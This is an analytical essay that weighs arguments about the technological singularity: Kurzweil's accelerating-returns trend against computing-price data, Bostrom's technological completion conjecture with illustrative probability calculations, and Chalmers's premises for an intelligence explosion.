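More and Kurzweil (2002), in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, agree about most of the future but disagree about how certain to be of it. More, the philosopher behind Humanity+'s definition of transhumanism, distinguishes several meanings of "Singularity", including a point beyond which nobody can predict anything and a sudden takeover by AI that leaves humans behind. He expects a "surge", in which change is very fast by historical standards but continuous, and people become posthuman in stages, probably gaining very long lives before superintelligence.

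More thinks a surge is highly likely, and his best guess is around the middle of the century, but he adds, "I do not see it as inevitable." It would take hard work and some luck, and biological warfare, a meteorite or a cultural revolt against change could prevent it. He also fears that the idea attracts people who want to be saved without effort, whom he calls "Passive Singularitarians". He had met advocates of very long life who didn't seem to exercise or eat well, because they trusted medicine to cure ageing in time. This is a practical objection to calling the transformation inevitable, because if it depends on people working for it, a widespread belief that it will come anyway makes it less likely.

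Kurzweil shares More's dislike of passivity and accepts the word "surge", since an exponential curve never becomes infinite. But his model only just avoids infinite growth at a definite date. The roboticist Hans Moravec had pointed out to him that inventions often multiply each other's effects, so computing power might rise faster than knowledge. Suppose that computing power V equals Wᵖ, where W is knowledge, and that knowledge grows at the rate V. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is 2, knowledge becomes infinite at a definite date. If p is ½, computing power rises only in a straight line. Kurzweil and Moravec discussed values of 1 and above, but the model also allows lower values, which would apply if each new discovery were harder to make than the last.

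More also doubts that faster computers will change life as quickly as they improve. Businesses used computers for decades before economists could see much effect on productivity, and expensive new software often fails because firms do not reorganise to use it. He suspects that slow-moving parts of technology and society will hold back the fast ones. Kurzweil answers that people are adopting new technologies faster and faster, that two world wars and the Great Depression hardly affected the underlying trends, and that legal and ethical obstacles are like "stones in the river of advancement". His example was the dispute over embryonic stem cells, which he said was pushing scientists to find ways of converting one kind of cell into another. Scientists found such a way in 2006, when Shinya Yamanaka's team in Japan turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells without using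 embryos.

Kurzweil answers More's worry about slow-moving parts by saying that people who still plough with oxen have not slowed down Intel. This reply works only if the fast part doesn't need the slow one. By Kurzweil's own estimates, the value for money of computing hardware was doubling every year and programmers' productivity every six years. At those rates, hardware would improve about nine-trillion-fold between 2002 and 2045, and programming only about 140-fold. Anything that needs both would arrive much later than hardware progress alone would suggest.

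More finds Kurzweil's analysis persuasive, but the history of such claims since the Enlightenment has made him "wary of all arguments to inevitability". Kurzweil calls their differences subtle, which is true of the date, since he puts their estimates only about five years apart. But More set out to challenge the idea that progress is "inevitable rather than simply highly likely", and Kurzweil never gives an argument for going from highly likely to inevitable.

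### Popper on trends and laws

The philosopher Karl Popper had already criticised this kind of reasoning in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He rejected the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its course. A scientific law describes what always happens under certain conditions, so scientists can test it repeatedly. A trend is a fact about one place and period, and it lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it. Popper's example was population, which may grow for centuries and then start to fall within a decade. He also argued that we cannot discover a universal law of evolution by observing the history of life on Earth, because it is a single case.

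Kurzweil can fairly reply that he offers a mechanism for the trend rather than just extrapolating it. Popper had no objection to explaining trends in this way. But on Kurzweil's explanation, growth stays exponential only while better tools speed up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down, investors keep funding it, and a new technology is ready each time an old one levels off.

Popper also argues that the course of history depends heavily on what people discover, and that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could describe a discovery of 2040 in full would already have made it, so nobody can scientifically predict the parts of history that depend on future discoveries.

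This is less damaging to Kurzweil than it looks, because someone can predict how well a technology will perform without knowing how it will work. An engineer in 1975 could have forecast the price of a calculation in 2000 without being able to design the chip. Popper himself allowed that economists might predict what will happen under given conditions. But Kurzweil also predicts particular inventions. In 2001 he expected robots the size of blood cells to be scanning brains from the inside by about 2030. Whether that is possible depends on discoveries nobody has made, and we cannot infer from falling prices that someone will make them.

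### Which technologies, and which decade

One of Bostrom's own three criticisms is that even well-established trends may end. Aircraft speeds, for example, rose greatly for half a century after the Wright brothers, but airliners now cruise at about the same speed as the jets of the late 1950s.

He also suspects that Kurzweil has chosen his examples from fields that happen to be growing fast. Most of Kurzweil's charts are about information technology, such as memory, communications and DNA sequencing. In drug development, by contrast, Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Kurzweil admits that other technologies improve more slowly than information technology, but he expects even those to improve exponentially. Drug development matters to his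 forecast because he predicts longer lives, and researchers have to test treatments on human bodies, which respond slowly however cheap computers are.

Finally, Bostrom suggests that the 1880s may have been more inventive than any recent decade, a view that the energy scholar Vaclav Smil has defended at length. That decade produced the first public power stations, the petrol car, the steam turbine, a practical alternating-current motor, cheap aluminium and the discovery of radio waves. Recent decades may have matched it, but if the rate of progress has doubled every ten years, the 2010s were over 8,000 times as inventive as the 1880s, and it is hard to think of any reasonable measure by which that is true.

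### The price of computing and the state of Moore's law

Kurzweil's best evidence is the long fall in the price of computing. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000, adjusted for inflation, would buy for 49 calculators and computers across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

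The economist William Nordhaus built a separate data series for *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He found that computing had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since people did it by hand. His series confirms that the improvement was enormous and continued from one technology to the next. But he also found a major break around the Second World War, whereas Kurzweil sees one smoothly accelerating curve.

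The years since 2001 are a better test, because Kurzweil had already published his formula. It implies that computing per dollar should by now be doubling in less than eleven months. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu studied 470 graphics processors, the chips that also run most AI, released between 2006 and 2021. They found that computing per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. That is a 64-fold improvement over fifteen years, compared with 33,000-fold if it had doubled every year. Chips that do less precise arithmetic for AI have improved faster, but still far more slowly than doubling every year.

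His forecast for 2023 was therefore too high. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in late 2022 for $1,599 (roughly $1,000 in 2001 money), can do about 660 trillion low-precision operations a second, around a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. His forecast for supercomputers was closer. He expected them to reach that figure by 2010, and they did in 2012, though partly because governments paid for much larger machines.

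The slowdown also makes his later dates more sensitive to errors in his estimate of the brain's complexity. Kurzweil says that if the brain turned out to be a thousand times more complex than he thought, matching it would take only about nine more years, and a factor of a billion would add about 24. With a doubling time of two and a half years, these delays become 25 and 75 years.

Moore's law covers only one of the five technologies. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. Kurzweil predicted that the law would end no later than 2019. Manufacturers are still increasing the number of transistors on a chip, but more slowly. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said in late 2023 that the doubling time was now closer to three years. Processor clock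 speeds, which used to rise with every generation, have risen very little since the mid-2000s.

Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to take over. This has happened only in part. Memory makers stack cells in hundreds of layers, but the transistors that do the calculating still sit mostly in a single layer of silicon. Much of the recent improvement has come from specialised chips that do many simple calculations at once, and AI companies have gained more computing power by buying more chips. These developments could be called a new paradigm, but they have not restored the growth rate that Kurzweil's curve requires.

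Moore's law also lasted partly because the industry kept increasing its effort. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), estimated that doubling chip density by then took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The industry needed this growing investment just to keep progress steady, whereas in Kurzweil's model it should have made progress accelerate. The model gives steady progress if p is ½. Computing power then grows exponentially while spending does, but only linearly once spending levels off.

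### What would make the trend a law

The trend would need a defined scope to count as a law. Kurzweil says it applies to "all of technology", but he tests it mainly on information technology. If the law covers slower fields, several of them are counterexamples to the rate he gives, and if it excludes them, it cannot be used to predict when ageing will end.

To count as a law, it would also have to rule out some possible outcomes. A long slowdown in computing could be interpreted as refuting it, or as the flat top of one S-curve before the next begins. Kurzweil's original claim that growth rates keep rising was testable, and computing prices since 2001 count strongly against it. The weaker claim that computing will keep getting cheaper exponentially, at some rate, has held up so far, but it gives no reason to expect the Singularity by 2045.

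The law also requires that each computing technology's successor arrive in time. Five technologies give only four transitions between them. A crude rule from the mathematician Laplace puts the chance of another success after *n* successes in *n* trials at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For four transitions that is 5/6, or 83 per cent, and the chance that the next two both succeed is 71 per cent. Engineers know far more about possible successors than this rule takes into account, but four successes are not enough to make the next one certain.

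If discoveries are getting harder, spending has to keep growing to maintain the pace of progress, but it cannot grow faster than the economy for ever. An industry that makes up 1 per cent of the economy and grows by 20 per cent a year, while the economy grows by 3 per cent, would take up all of it in about thirty years. Kurzweil could reply that intelligent machines will make the economy itself grow much faster, but then his law depends on the transformation it is meant to predict.

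In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil came close to accepting that his law is conditional. He wrote that even on the right kind of chart, one may extend the line only after checking that the paradigms needed to continue it "are available and will not saturate".

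## Bostrom's argument that technology will be completed unless it stops

Nick Bostrom's argument in *The Future of Humanity* requires only that research continue, at whatever speed, for as long as it takes, so the slowdown in computing since 2001 does little to weaken it. His main claim, which he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture, is that if scientific and technological development efforts do not "effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...".

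### What the conjecture covers

Bostrom uses "technology" to mean any useful information that people can pass on, so the term covers language and double-entry bookkeeping as well as tractors. A technology is possible if physical laws and material limits allow it. A capability is something a technology lets people do, such as crossing an ocean by air. The conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular machines, so it would not be refuted if nobody ever built another passenger airship.

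Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large but finite box. The sand piles up first where you pour it, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills. In the same way, governments can speed up a capability by funding it, but they cannot prevent it forever by funding something else. Researchers will reach it by an indirect route, or general progress will make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Neural networks are a fair example. Few researchers worked on them in the 1990s, but in 2012 a small team in Toronto trained a record-breaking image classifier on two graphics cards sold for video games.

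Bostrom says that the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to achieve. Or people might never develop a technology that they could develop, even though research in general continues. A permanent ban on one important technology would be an example, if no other technology gave the same capability.

One can also accept the conjecture but expect technological development to stop. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) class Bostrom as a "weak transformationalist", someone who thinks a transformation is likely but not guaranteed. They say his view requires present technological trends to continue indefinitely and superintelligence to be feasible, but it requires neither. Research can continue even if every trend slows down, and doctors could produce a posthuman condition by controlling ageing, without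 superintelligence. His position is therefore harder to refute than their summary suggests, but also less informative about when a transformation will happen.

### Obtaining a capability and using it

Bostrom stresses that people may obtain a capability and not use it. Nuclear weapons are close to an example. The Cold War powers had 70,000 warheads at the peak, but nobody has detonated one in war since 1945. He thinks the uses of a technology are hard to predict because they depend on the order in which inventions arrive, on laws and customs, and on chance.

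Bostrom thinks it is somewhat easier to foresee which capabilities people will obtain. He relies on what Eric Drexler, an early advocate of nanotechnology, calls "theoretical applied science", which uses established physics and computer simulation to work out how something would behave before anyone can build it. For example, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that a rocket burning liquid fuel could reach orbit, 54 years before engineers launched the first satellite.

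### The conjecture in Bostrom's later work

Bostrom repeated the conjecture in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the risks of advanced AI. *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, also traces it to a talk he gave that year. In the book, he considers scientists who say that cutting funding for a dangerous field is futile because someone will develop the technology anyway. He points out that they hardly ever call increasing funding futile. If the conjecture is true, funding doesn't change which capabilities people eventually have, but it still affects when they get them and in what order.

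Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), applies the same idea to dangerous inventions. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful), but a black one would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. He leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but writes that if it does and research continues, "we will eventually reach it and pull it out". He adds that even if people are bound to develop every possible technology, they would do well to develop protective ones before the destructive ones they protect against.

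In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and govern it well, and asks what would then give life meaning. He says human nature would be "entirely malleable" at technological maturity, which he defined in 2019 as having close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that is feasible. Because he assumes this completed state instead of arguing that it will be reached, the book does not make his conjecture any more likely to be true.

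### Four kinds of future

Even if people obtained every capability, the human condition might not change, because they might leave the important ones unused. Bostrom therefore needs another argument to conclude what will happen. He proceeds by elimination, sorting possible futures into four families (extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity) and arguing that recurrent collapse and plateau are unlikely to last.

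Bostrom doubts that volcanoes or meteorites will drive humanity extinct soon, because humanity has survived them for tens of thousands of years. He thinks the greatest risks come from human activity. The worst risks of this century come from technologies that people have yet to develop, such as engineered viruses and superintelligent machines, so the research needed to complete technology is also the main threat to its completion.

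In the second family of scenarios, civilisation collapses, recovers and collapses again without end. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter attributed past collapses to diminishing returns, as societies solved problems by adding officials, armies and colonies until these used more resources than they brought in. The geographer Jared Diamond put more weight on environmental damage such as deforestation and exhausted soil. But all known collapses were local, and other societies carried on. An endless global cycle needs a cause strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation, including those that know what happened to earlier ones, but never strong enough to kill everybody. Bostrom thinks such a fine balance is unlikely to last. He also finds it hard to imagine a collapse that people survive but can never recover from.

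The last few centuries of progress do not rule out a cyclical history. As Bostrom notes, technology can advance steadily for a long time within one phase of a cycle, and people living in that phase would see only the advance. He argues against a cycle because it would need a delicate balance. That is a good reason to think a cycle improbable, but it does not show that one is impossible.

The fourth family is posthumanity, which humanity might reach gradually or in a sudden burst of growth. Bostrom points out that how suddenly the change happens is a separate question from how soon. Uploading would almost certainly be enough to reach posthumanity, because uploaded minds could copy themselves in minutes or hours, need not age and could live in virtual reality. These abilities would meet the conditions on his list for population, lifespan and control of the senses.

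If both middle families of scenarios eventually end, only extinction and posthumanity remain. In his shorter 2009 chapter, Bostrom writes that if we avoid existential catastrophe, it would be "myopic" to assume that technology will never transform human nature.

### Why he doubts a plateau

A plateau could begin now or at some higher level of technology. Bostrom finds a plateau beginning now implausible because it would mean that humanity had reached its final condition during the fastest change in its history. He calculates that if the world economy kept growing as it had in the previous half-century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost fifty times richer by 2100. These figures are probably too high, since in the shorter chapter he gives recent growth as about 3 per cent a year, which from 2007 implies an economy about three and a half times larger by 2050 and sixteen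 times larger by 2100. Even that is far from a standstill, though a falling population, for example, could slow growth.

He also lists technologies he can already foresee, including drugs that adjust personality and treatments for ageing. He asks people who doubt that these will come whether they doubt their "ultimate feasibility" or only the timescale. The question is useful because someone who thinks nobody will control ageing this century may have no view about the next ten thousand years.

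The second version, in which technology advances for a while and then levels off, needs something to stop it. Bostrom considers three explanations.

One possibility is that the laws of physics forbid a posthuman condition. Bostrom finds no sign of this, and there is good evidence that physics allows some items on his list. Greenland sharks, for instance, can live for at least 270 years, so physics doesn't limit vertebrates to a human lifespan.

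Another possibility is that the technology is too difficult. If difficulty just means a long series of feasible steps, people will still complete it, only later. Difficulty would stop them permanently only if every route required systems so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build them by trial and error or test their parts separately. Bostrom cites three arguments of this kind. The sociologist Charles Perrow held that adding safety devices to a complex system can cause accidents, because the devices interact in unexpected ways. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier claimed that software had hit a complexity barrier. Critics of atom-by-atom manufacturing have made similar arguments informally. Bostrom replies that such a barrier would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI alike. That is more likely than he suggests, since all three depend on people's ability to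 manage complicated systems and might fail together. But evolution produced brains and immune systems by trial and error, so that method can produce very complex systems.

### The difficulties of permanent renunciation

The remaining explanation is that people decide to stop. Bostrom raises four difficulties for it. Enough people would have to become unwilling to continue research that now looks unstoppable. They would have to enforce the decision everywhere, so that no country or underground movement could continue it. The policy would have to survive for tens of thousands of years and beyond. And whatever brought this about would have to avoid creating a posthuman condition itself, as worldwide mind control might.

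In the 2019 paper he illustrates the second difficulty with a thought experiment. He imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had also found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If the United States had banned nuclear physics, Bostrom argues, physicists who had lost their jobs would have tried to guess why. Some would have worked it out and told others, and scientists abroad would have discovered it for themselves. When many people can each act alone, the probability that at least one does so tends to one. For example, if a thousand people each had an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing the secret, the chance of it staying secret would be about 1 in 23,000.

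This is the hardest kind of technology to control, because it consists entirely of an idea that fits in one sentence. Real nuclear weapons require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Partly for that reason, only nine states have nuclear weapons. Technologies that need large factories or rare materials would be much easier to renounce, at least until general progress removed that need.

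Bostrom calls general renunciation of technology "exceedingly unpromising". He defines technology so broadly that people would have to stop inventing almost anything, and he thinks the resulting stagnation would be an existential catastrophe. That is a reason to oppose renunciation, but not evidence that it won't happen. He supports limited restraint, for example over the use of lasers to enrich uranium. Actual attempts at restraint, over human genome editing and frontier AI, have also been limited.

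But humanity could stay on a plateau without halting all technological development. People would only have to give up the few technologies that could carry them past the thresholds for a posthuman condition, and they could go on improving crops and bridges. Bostrom's best reply draws on his image of sand filling a box. As knowledge grows in neighbouring fields, a forbidden technology gets cheaper and easier to develop in secret, so a partial ban becomes harder to enforce every century.

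### Why the merely human band gets less likely

Bostrom draws his four families as lines on a graph, with time along the bottom and the level of technological development up the side. He then redraws the graph over a much longer period and a much wider range of development. The human condition becomes a narrow band, and he says the lines that stay inside that band for ever begin to look "increasingly peculiar".

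Bostrom's graph, which he calls a mere schematic, proves little, because changing the scale can make any band look narrow. His argument depends instead on probability. If a civilisation has some chance in each period of leaving the band, upwards to posthumanity or downwards to extinction, its chance of still being inside shrinks with each period. Bostrom thinks a plateau is more likely to last than a cycle of collapses, because a cycle gives civilisation repeated opportunities to escape or die out, whereas a plateau might be completely static.

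The chance of transformation also depends on what people are doing. According to Bostrom, our species has existed for about 200,000 years, and for most of that time technology changed too slowly for anyone to notice. The chance of transformation in any one century must have been tiny. It is larger now because people do science and build on each other's results, and it could become tiny again if they stopped.

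### Working out the chances

Simple arithmetic shows what "eventually" can and cannot guarantee. All the probabilities that follow are illustrative. Suppose that in every century that begins with the human condition still in place, there is a 10 per cent chance of transformation, a 2 per cent chance of extinction and a 1 per cent chance of permanent stasis. The chance that none of them happens is then 87 per cent. For transformation to come first in the third century, say, two centuries must pass without any of the three, which has a probability of 0.87², and then transformation must happen. Adding up all the centuries gives:

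P(transformation first) = 0.10 × (1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + …) = 0.10 / (1 − 0.87) = 10/13

The probability is 10/13, or about 77 per cent. Extinction comes first with probability 2/13, or 15 per cent, and stasis with probability 1/13, or 8 per cent. There is a 99.9 per cent chance that one of the three will have happened after fifty centuries, but waiting longer does not raise the 77 per cent, because extinction and stasis are permanent. The result depends only on the relative sizes of the three hazards, so if all were ten times smaller, the wait would be about ten times longer but the result would still be 10/13.

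Now suppose that there are no rivals, but the 10 per cent chance halves every century, to 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on. The chance that transformation never happens is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …

which comes to about 81 per cent. Transformation therefore has only about a 19 per cent chance of ever happening, and more than half of that chance falls in the first century.

Transformation can also be certain to happen eventually even if its hazard keeps shrinking. If the hazard is 10 per cent divided by the number of the century (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 per cent and so on), transformation will happen with probability one, but the chance that it has happened reaches 50 per cent only after about 53,000 years. In general, an event without rivals is certain to happen eventually if its hazards add up to infinity, and may never happen if they add up to a finite number.

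| Chance of transformation per century | Rivals per century | Chance that transformation ever happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, constant | None | 100% |
| 10%, constant | 2% extinction, 1% stasis | 77% |
| 10%, divided by the number of the century | None | 100%, but very slowly |
| 10%, halving every century | None | 19% |
| 10%, halving every century | 2% extinction, 1% stasis | 18% |

An event is therefore certain to happen eventually only if nothing else can end the process first and the event's chance of happening in each period does not fall too fast. Bostrom takes both conditions into account in his argument about recurrent collapse.

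He also suggests that the risk of extinction may fall after a few critical centuries. If both rivals in the first example disappeared after five centuries, the chance of transformation would rise from 77 to 88 per cent. One of his reasons is that a superintelligence would guide civilisation, but the transformation would probably have happened by then. Another is that people may live in self-sustaining colonies on other planets. This supports the argument better, since they could still be living ordinary human lives.

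The hazards may also be linked, although the calculation keeps them fixed. In the urn model, faster research brings forward both the discoveries that could transform humanity and those that could destroy it. Slowing all research equally might delay both without changing which comes first, so Bostrom prefers to change the order of discoveries.

### Capabilities that might stay out of reach

Bostrom's argument that difficulty only causes delay depends on people having enough time. Suppose that a posthuman condition is forty feasible steps away, and that the first step takes one year and each later step takes twice as long as the one before. The first twenty steps would take about a million years. All forty would take about a trillion years, or about eighty times the present age of the universe. This would not make the conjecture false, but humanity would almost certainly die out before finishing.

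Some evidence suggests that research is getting harder. Fisher and Severini describe a possible future they call Stagnation, in which bottlenecks multiply faster than people can invent ways past them. They cite Bloom and colleagues' estimate that research productivity is halving about every thirteen years. If that continued forever and research effort stayed constant, all future research would produce only about nineteen years' worth of progress at today's pace.

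This extrapolation is too pessimistic, however. Research productivity presumably falls because people have already made the easier discoveries, not simply because time passes. If research slowed, productivity would also fall more slowly, and total progress need not have any limit. Bostrom could add that many steps do not depend on one another, so different teams can attempt them at once. But his conclusion also requires difficulty to grow slowly enough for people to finish before something kills them, and he has no argument that it does.

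### Regimes that could last

Someone who expects a plateau might say that the four difficulties of renunciation apply only to a world of competing states. Bostrom himself supplies much of this argument. In the shorter chapter he describes a "singleton", a world order with a single independent agent at the highest level. In the past, when one country stopped growing, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. A singleton would have no outside competitor, and new methods of surveillance might protect it from revolt.

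The history of the wheel shows how much outsiders can matter. People in ancient Mexico made small figures with working wheels, but for more than a thousand years they built no carts, perhaps because they had no animals to pull them. Wheeled transport arrived with the Spanish, and without outsiders it might never have come. A singleton would never have outsiders to bring it the technologies it had failed to develop.

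Bostrom's main reply is his fourth difficulty, that a regime able to control everyone forever might itself amount to a posthuman condition. That seems right for mind control but doubtful for surveillance. In 2019 he imagined everyone wearing a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, which computers would monitor for signs of an attack. He described the tag as only slightly more advanced than existing devices. People under such a regime could have ordinary lifespans and minds, and the regime would meet none of the specific items on his list. It could count as posthuman only under the last item, which covers equally profound changes.

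Any regime would also struggle to last. If a world government had a 1 per cent chance of losing control each century, it would have less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving for a hundred thousand years. The government might get better at staying in power, which would make this figure too low. Bostrom accepts that permanent stasis is possible and argues only that it is unlikely. His position is reasonable, but it does not exclude stasis, which is one of the rival possibilities in the calculation.

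### Whether anything could refute the conjecture

Fisher and Severini argue that the questions behind this debate, such as whether technological growth will continue or stagnate, are "not liable to scientific proof". The conjecture is especially hard to test. If research continues and some capability is still missing, the conjecture's defenders can say that there has not been enough time, that the capability is unimportant, or that it was never possible. If research stops, the conjecture no longer applies.

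A claim can deserve belief even when no amount of waiting would refute it. Physicists are confident that any given atom of uranium-238 will eventually decay, although its half-life is about 4.5 billion years, because they have measured the decay rate in huge numbers of other atoms. Bostrom has nothing like a measured rate, only a record of capabilities that people wanted for centuries and eventually got, such as flight and turning one metal into another. That record is encouraging, but it is biased, because nobody can yet tell which of the capabilities we still lack will never be achieved.

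Because the conjecture gives no dates, it has never had to be postponed. Bostrom noted in 2009 that the expected date of the singularity had moved later by about one year per year between Good's forecast in 1965 and Kurzweil's in 2005. Forecasters who expect technology to level off have also made mistakes. Fisher and Severini cite Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil who fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet in the early 2000s and expected use to settle at about 72 per cent. Use in the United States is now about 92 per cent and still rising.

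## Chalmers's argument from feasible superintelligence

In Bostrom's conjecture, people do the research, and they might die out before they finish if each discovery is much harder than the last. Machines that were better than people at research could avoid this problem, because they could work on designing better machines.

The idea goes back to Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. From this, Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

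He was certain only of this last step. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century, and fairly probable that people could get from a machine of human level to an ultraintelligent one. He said an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

Even the step Good called unquestionable has a gap. A machine that is better at design than its designers can probably make something better than itself, but Good gives no reason to think each improvement will be as large as the one before.

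Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" for this kind of event. Vinge (1993) begins *The Coming Technological Singularity* by flatly predicting that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. He then says he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and later that "maybe it won't happen at all".

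Vinge is unsure whether the Singularity is possible. At a workshop in 1992, most participants expected computer hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe. In that case, he writes, machines might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware would stop improving because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, and there might never be a Singularity.

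Vinge has no doubt about the next step, writing that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argues that automation brings such large economic and military advantages that anyone who forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. This is a good reason to expect one country's ban to fail. But Vinge also says that progress would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of it. In that case, some group would have to carry on the research against all of them, and he does not say who that might be.

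### Three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, thought that academics had neglected Good's argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets it out so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

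1. Before long, someone will create AI, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again absent defeaters.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which are much more cautious timescales than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the probability of it before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half". He gives no probability for the second or third premise or for the absence of defeaters, so readers cannot tell from the paper how likely he thinks superintelligence is.

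Chalmers has two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the simulation would be an AI. The physicist Roger Penrose argues that no computer could do what human minds do. Chalmers replies that Penrose still thinks the brain is a physical mechanism that uses unusual quantum processes, and that engineers could use those processes too. The philosopher John Searle argues that a simulated brain might understand nothing. Chalmers sets this aside and measures intelligence only by behaviour, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would hugely affect the world whether or not it had a mind. He thinks the best remaining objection is that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain in ways no machine could copy. He finds little evidence for this but does not consider the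 matter settled.

The other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom objected that our existence is weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily, for the same reason that it could not refute Ayala's tiny estimate of the chance. In a later paper, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries and accepted that such worries were serious enough to make the evolutionary argument secondary. He now relied mainly on brain simulation. He allowed a century for simulating cells and their connections, another for the rest of the brain's structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings, but admitted that these estimates "are not science".

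Developers built the most capable AI systems of the 2020s using machine learning, which Chalmers had listed as a possibility besides these two routes. This makes his second premise easier to defend, because that premise depends on how people produce the first AI.

For the second premise he needs an "extendible" method, his term for one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm. Having children, the usual way of producing human-level intelligence, is not extendible, because, as he points out, doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain is not obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Anyone who rejects the premise has to believe that human beings are already about as intelligent as anything can easily become,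 or that our ability to create intelligence ends exactly at our own level. Either would be a strange coincidence. In chess and Go, where progress is easy to measure, programs overtook the best human players and went on improving.

### The proportionality thesis

The third premise is the hardest to support. Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and he calls this the proportionality thesis. If the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers, the thesis implies that it can design a machine at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and that machine can do the same. After 49 generations, the machines would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designers.

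The result is very different if returns diminish. Chalmers gives the example of a 10 per cent improvement that leads to one of only 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine is better than the last, as Good said it would be, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent.

Chalmers's main evidence against diminishing returns is a comparison between Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, and an average person. He considers the difference in their design abilities relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

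A teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. Teaching people to teach is a kind of teaching, so a "superteacher" could produce even better teachers, who could produce better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion". Few people expect this to happen. A teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and human brains limit how much any pupil can learn. Machine designers may avoid the second problem because they can replace the hardware, but the first still applies to them, since it is a doubt about the proportionality thesis.

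In his reply, Chalmers says that the success of his argument may depend largely on this thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on it. He also has no conclusive argument that superintelligence is possible. His fallback is that speed and numbers might be enough. If a machine could achieve in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, he thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. This is a good answer to someone who thinks humans are near the limit of intelligence. However, the Manhattan Project spent much of its time building factories to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking would not have shortened that work in the same proportion.

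Chalmers also shows that the argument works without a single quantity called intelligence, as long as some ability, such as programming, helps machines create successors with more of that ability. But then only that ability is sure to grow explosively, and other abilities will grow with it only to the extent that they are correlated with it. He thinks this is more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

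### Defeaters

Chalmers defines defeaters as whatever stops people or machines from using their existing ability to create intelligent systems. If anything that prevents superintelligence counted as a defeater, his argument would be trivially true. Under his narrower definition, the argument fails if the proportionality thesis is false because the ability itself runs out, since a lack of ability doesn't count as a defeater.

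Chalmers divides defeaters into situational and motivational ones. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Motivational defeaters arise when people or machines do not want to continue, or when someone stops them. He admits that shortages are a borderline case, because it is unclear whether someone without the resources for a project has the ability to carry it out.

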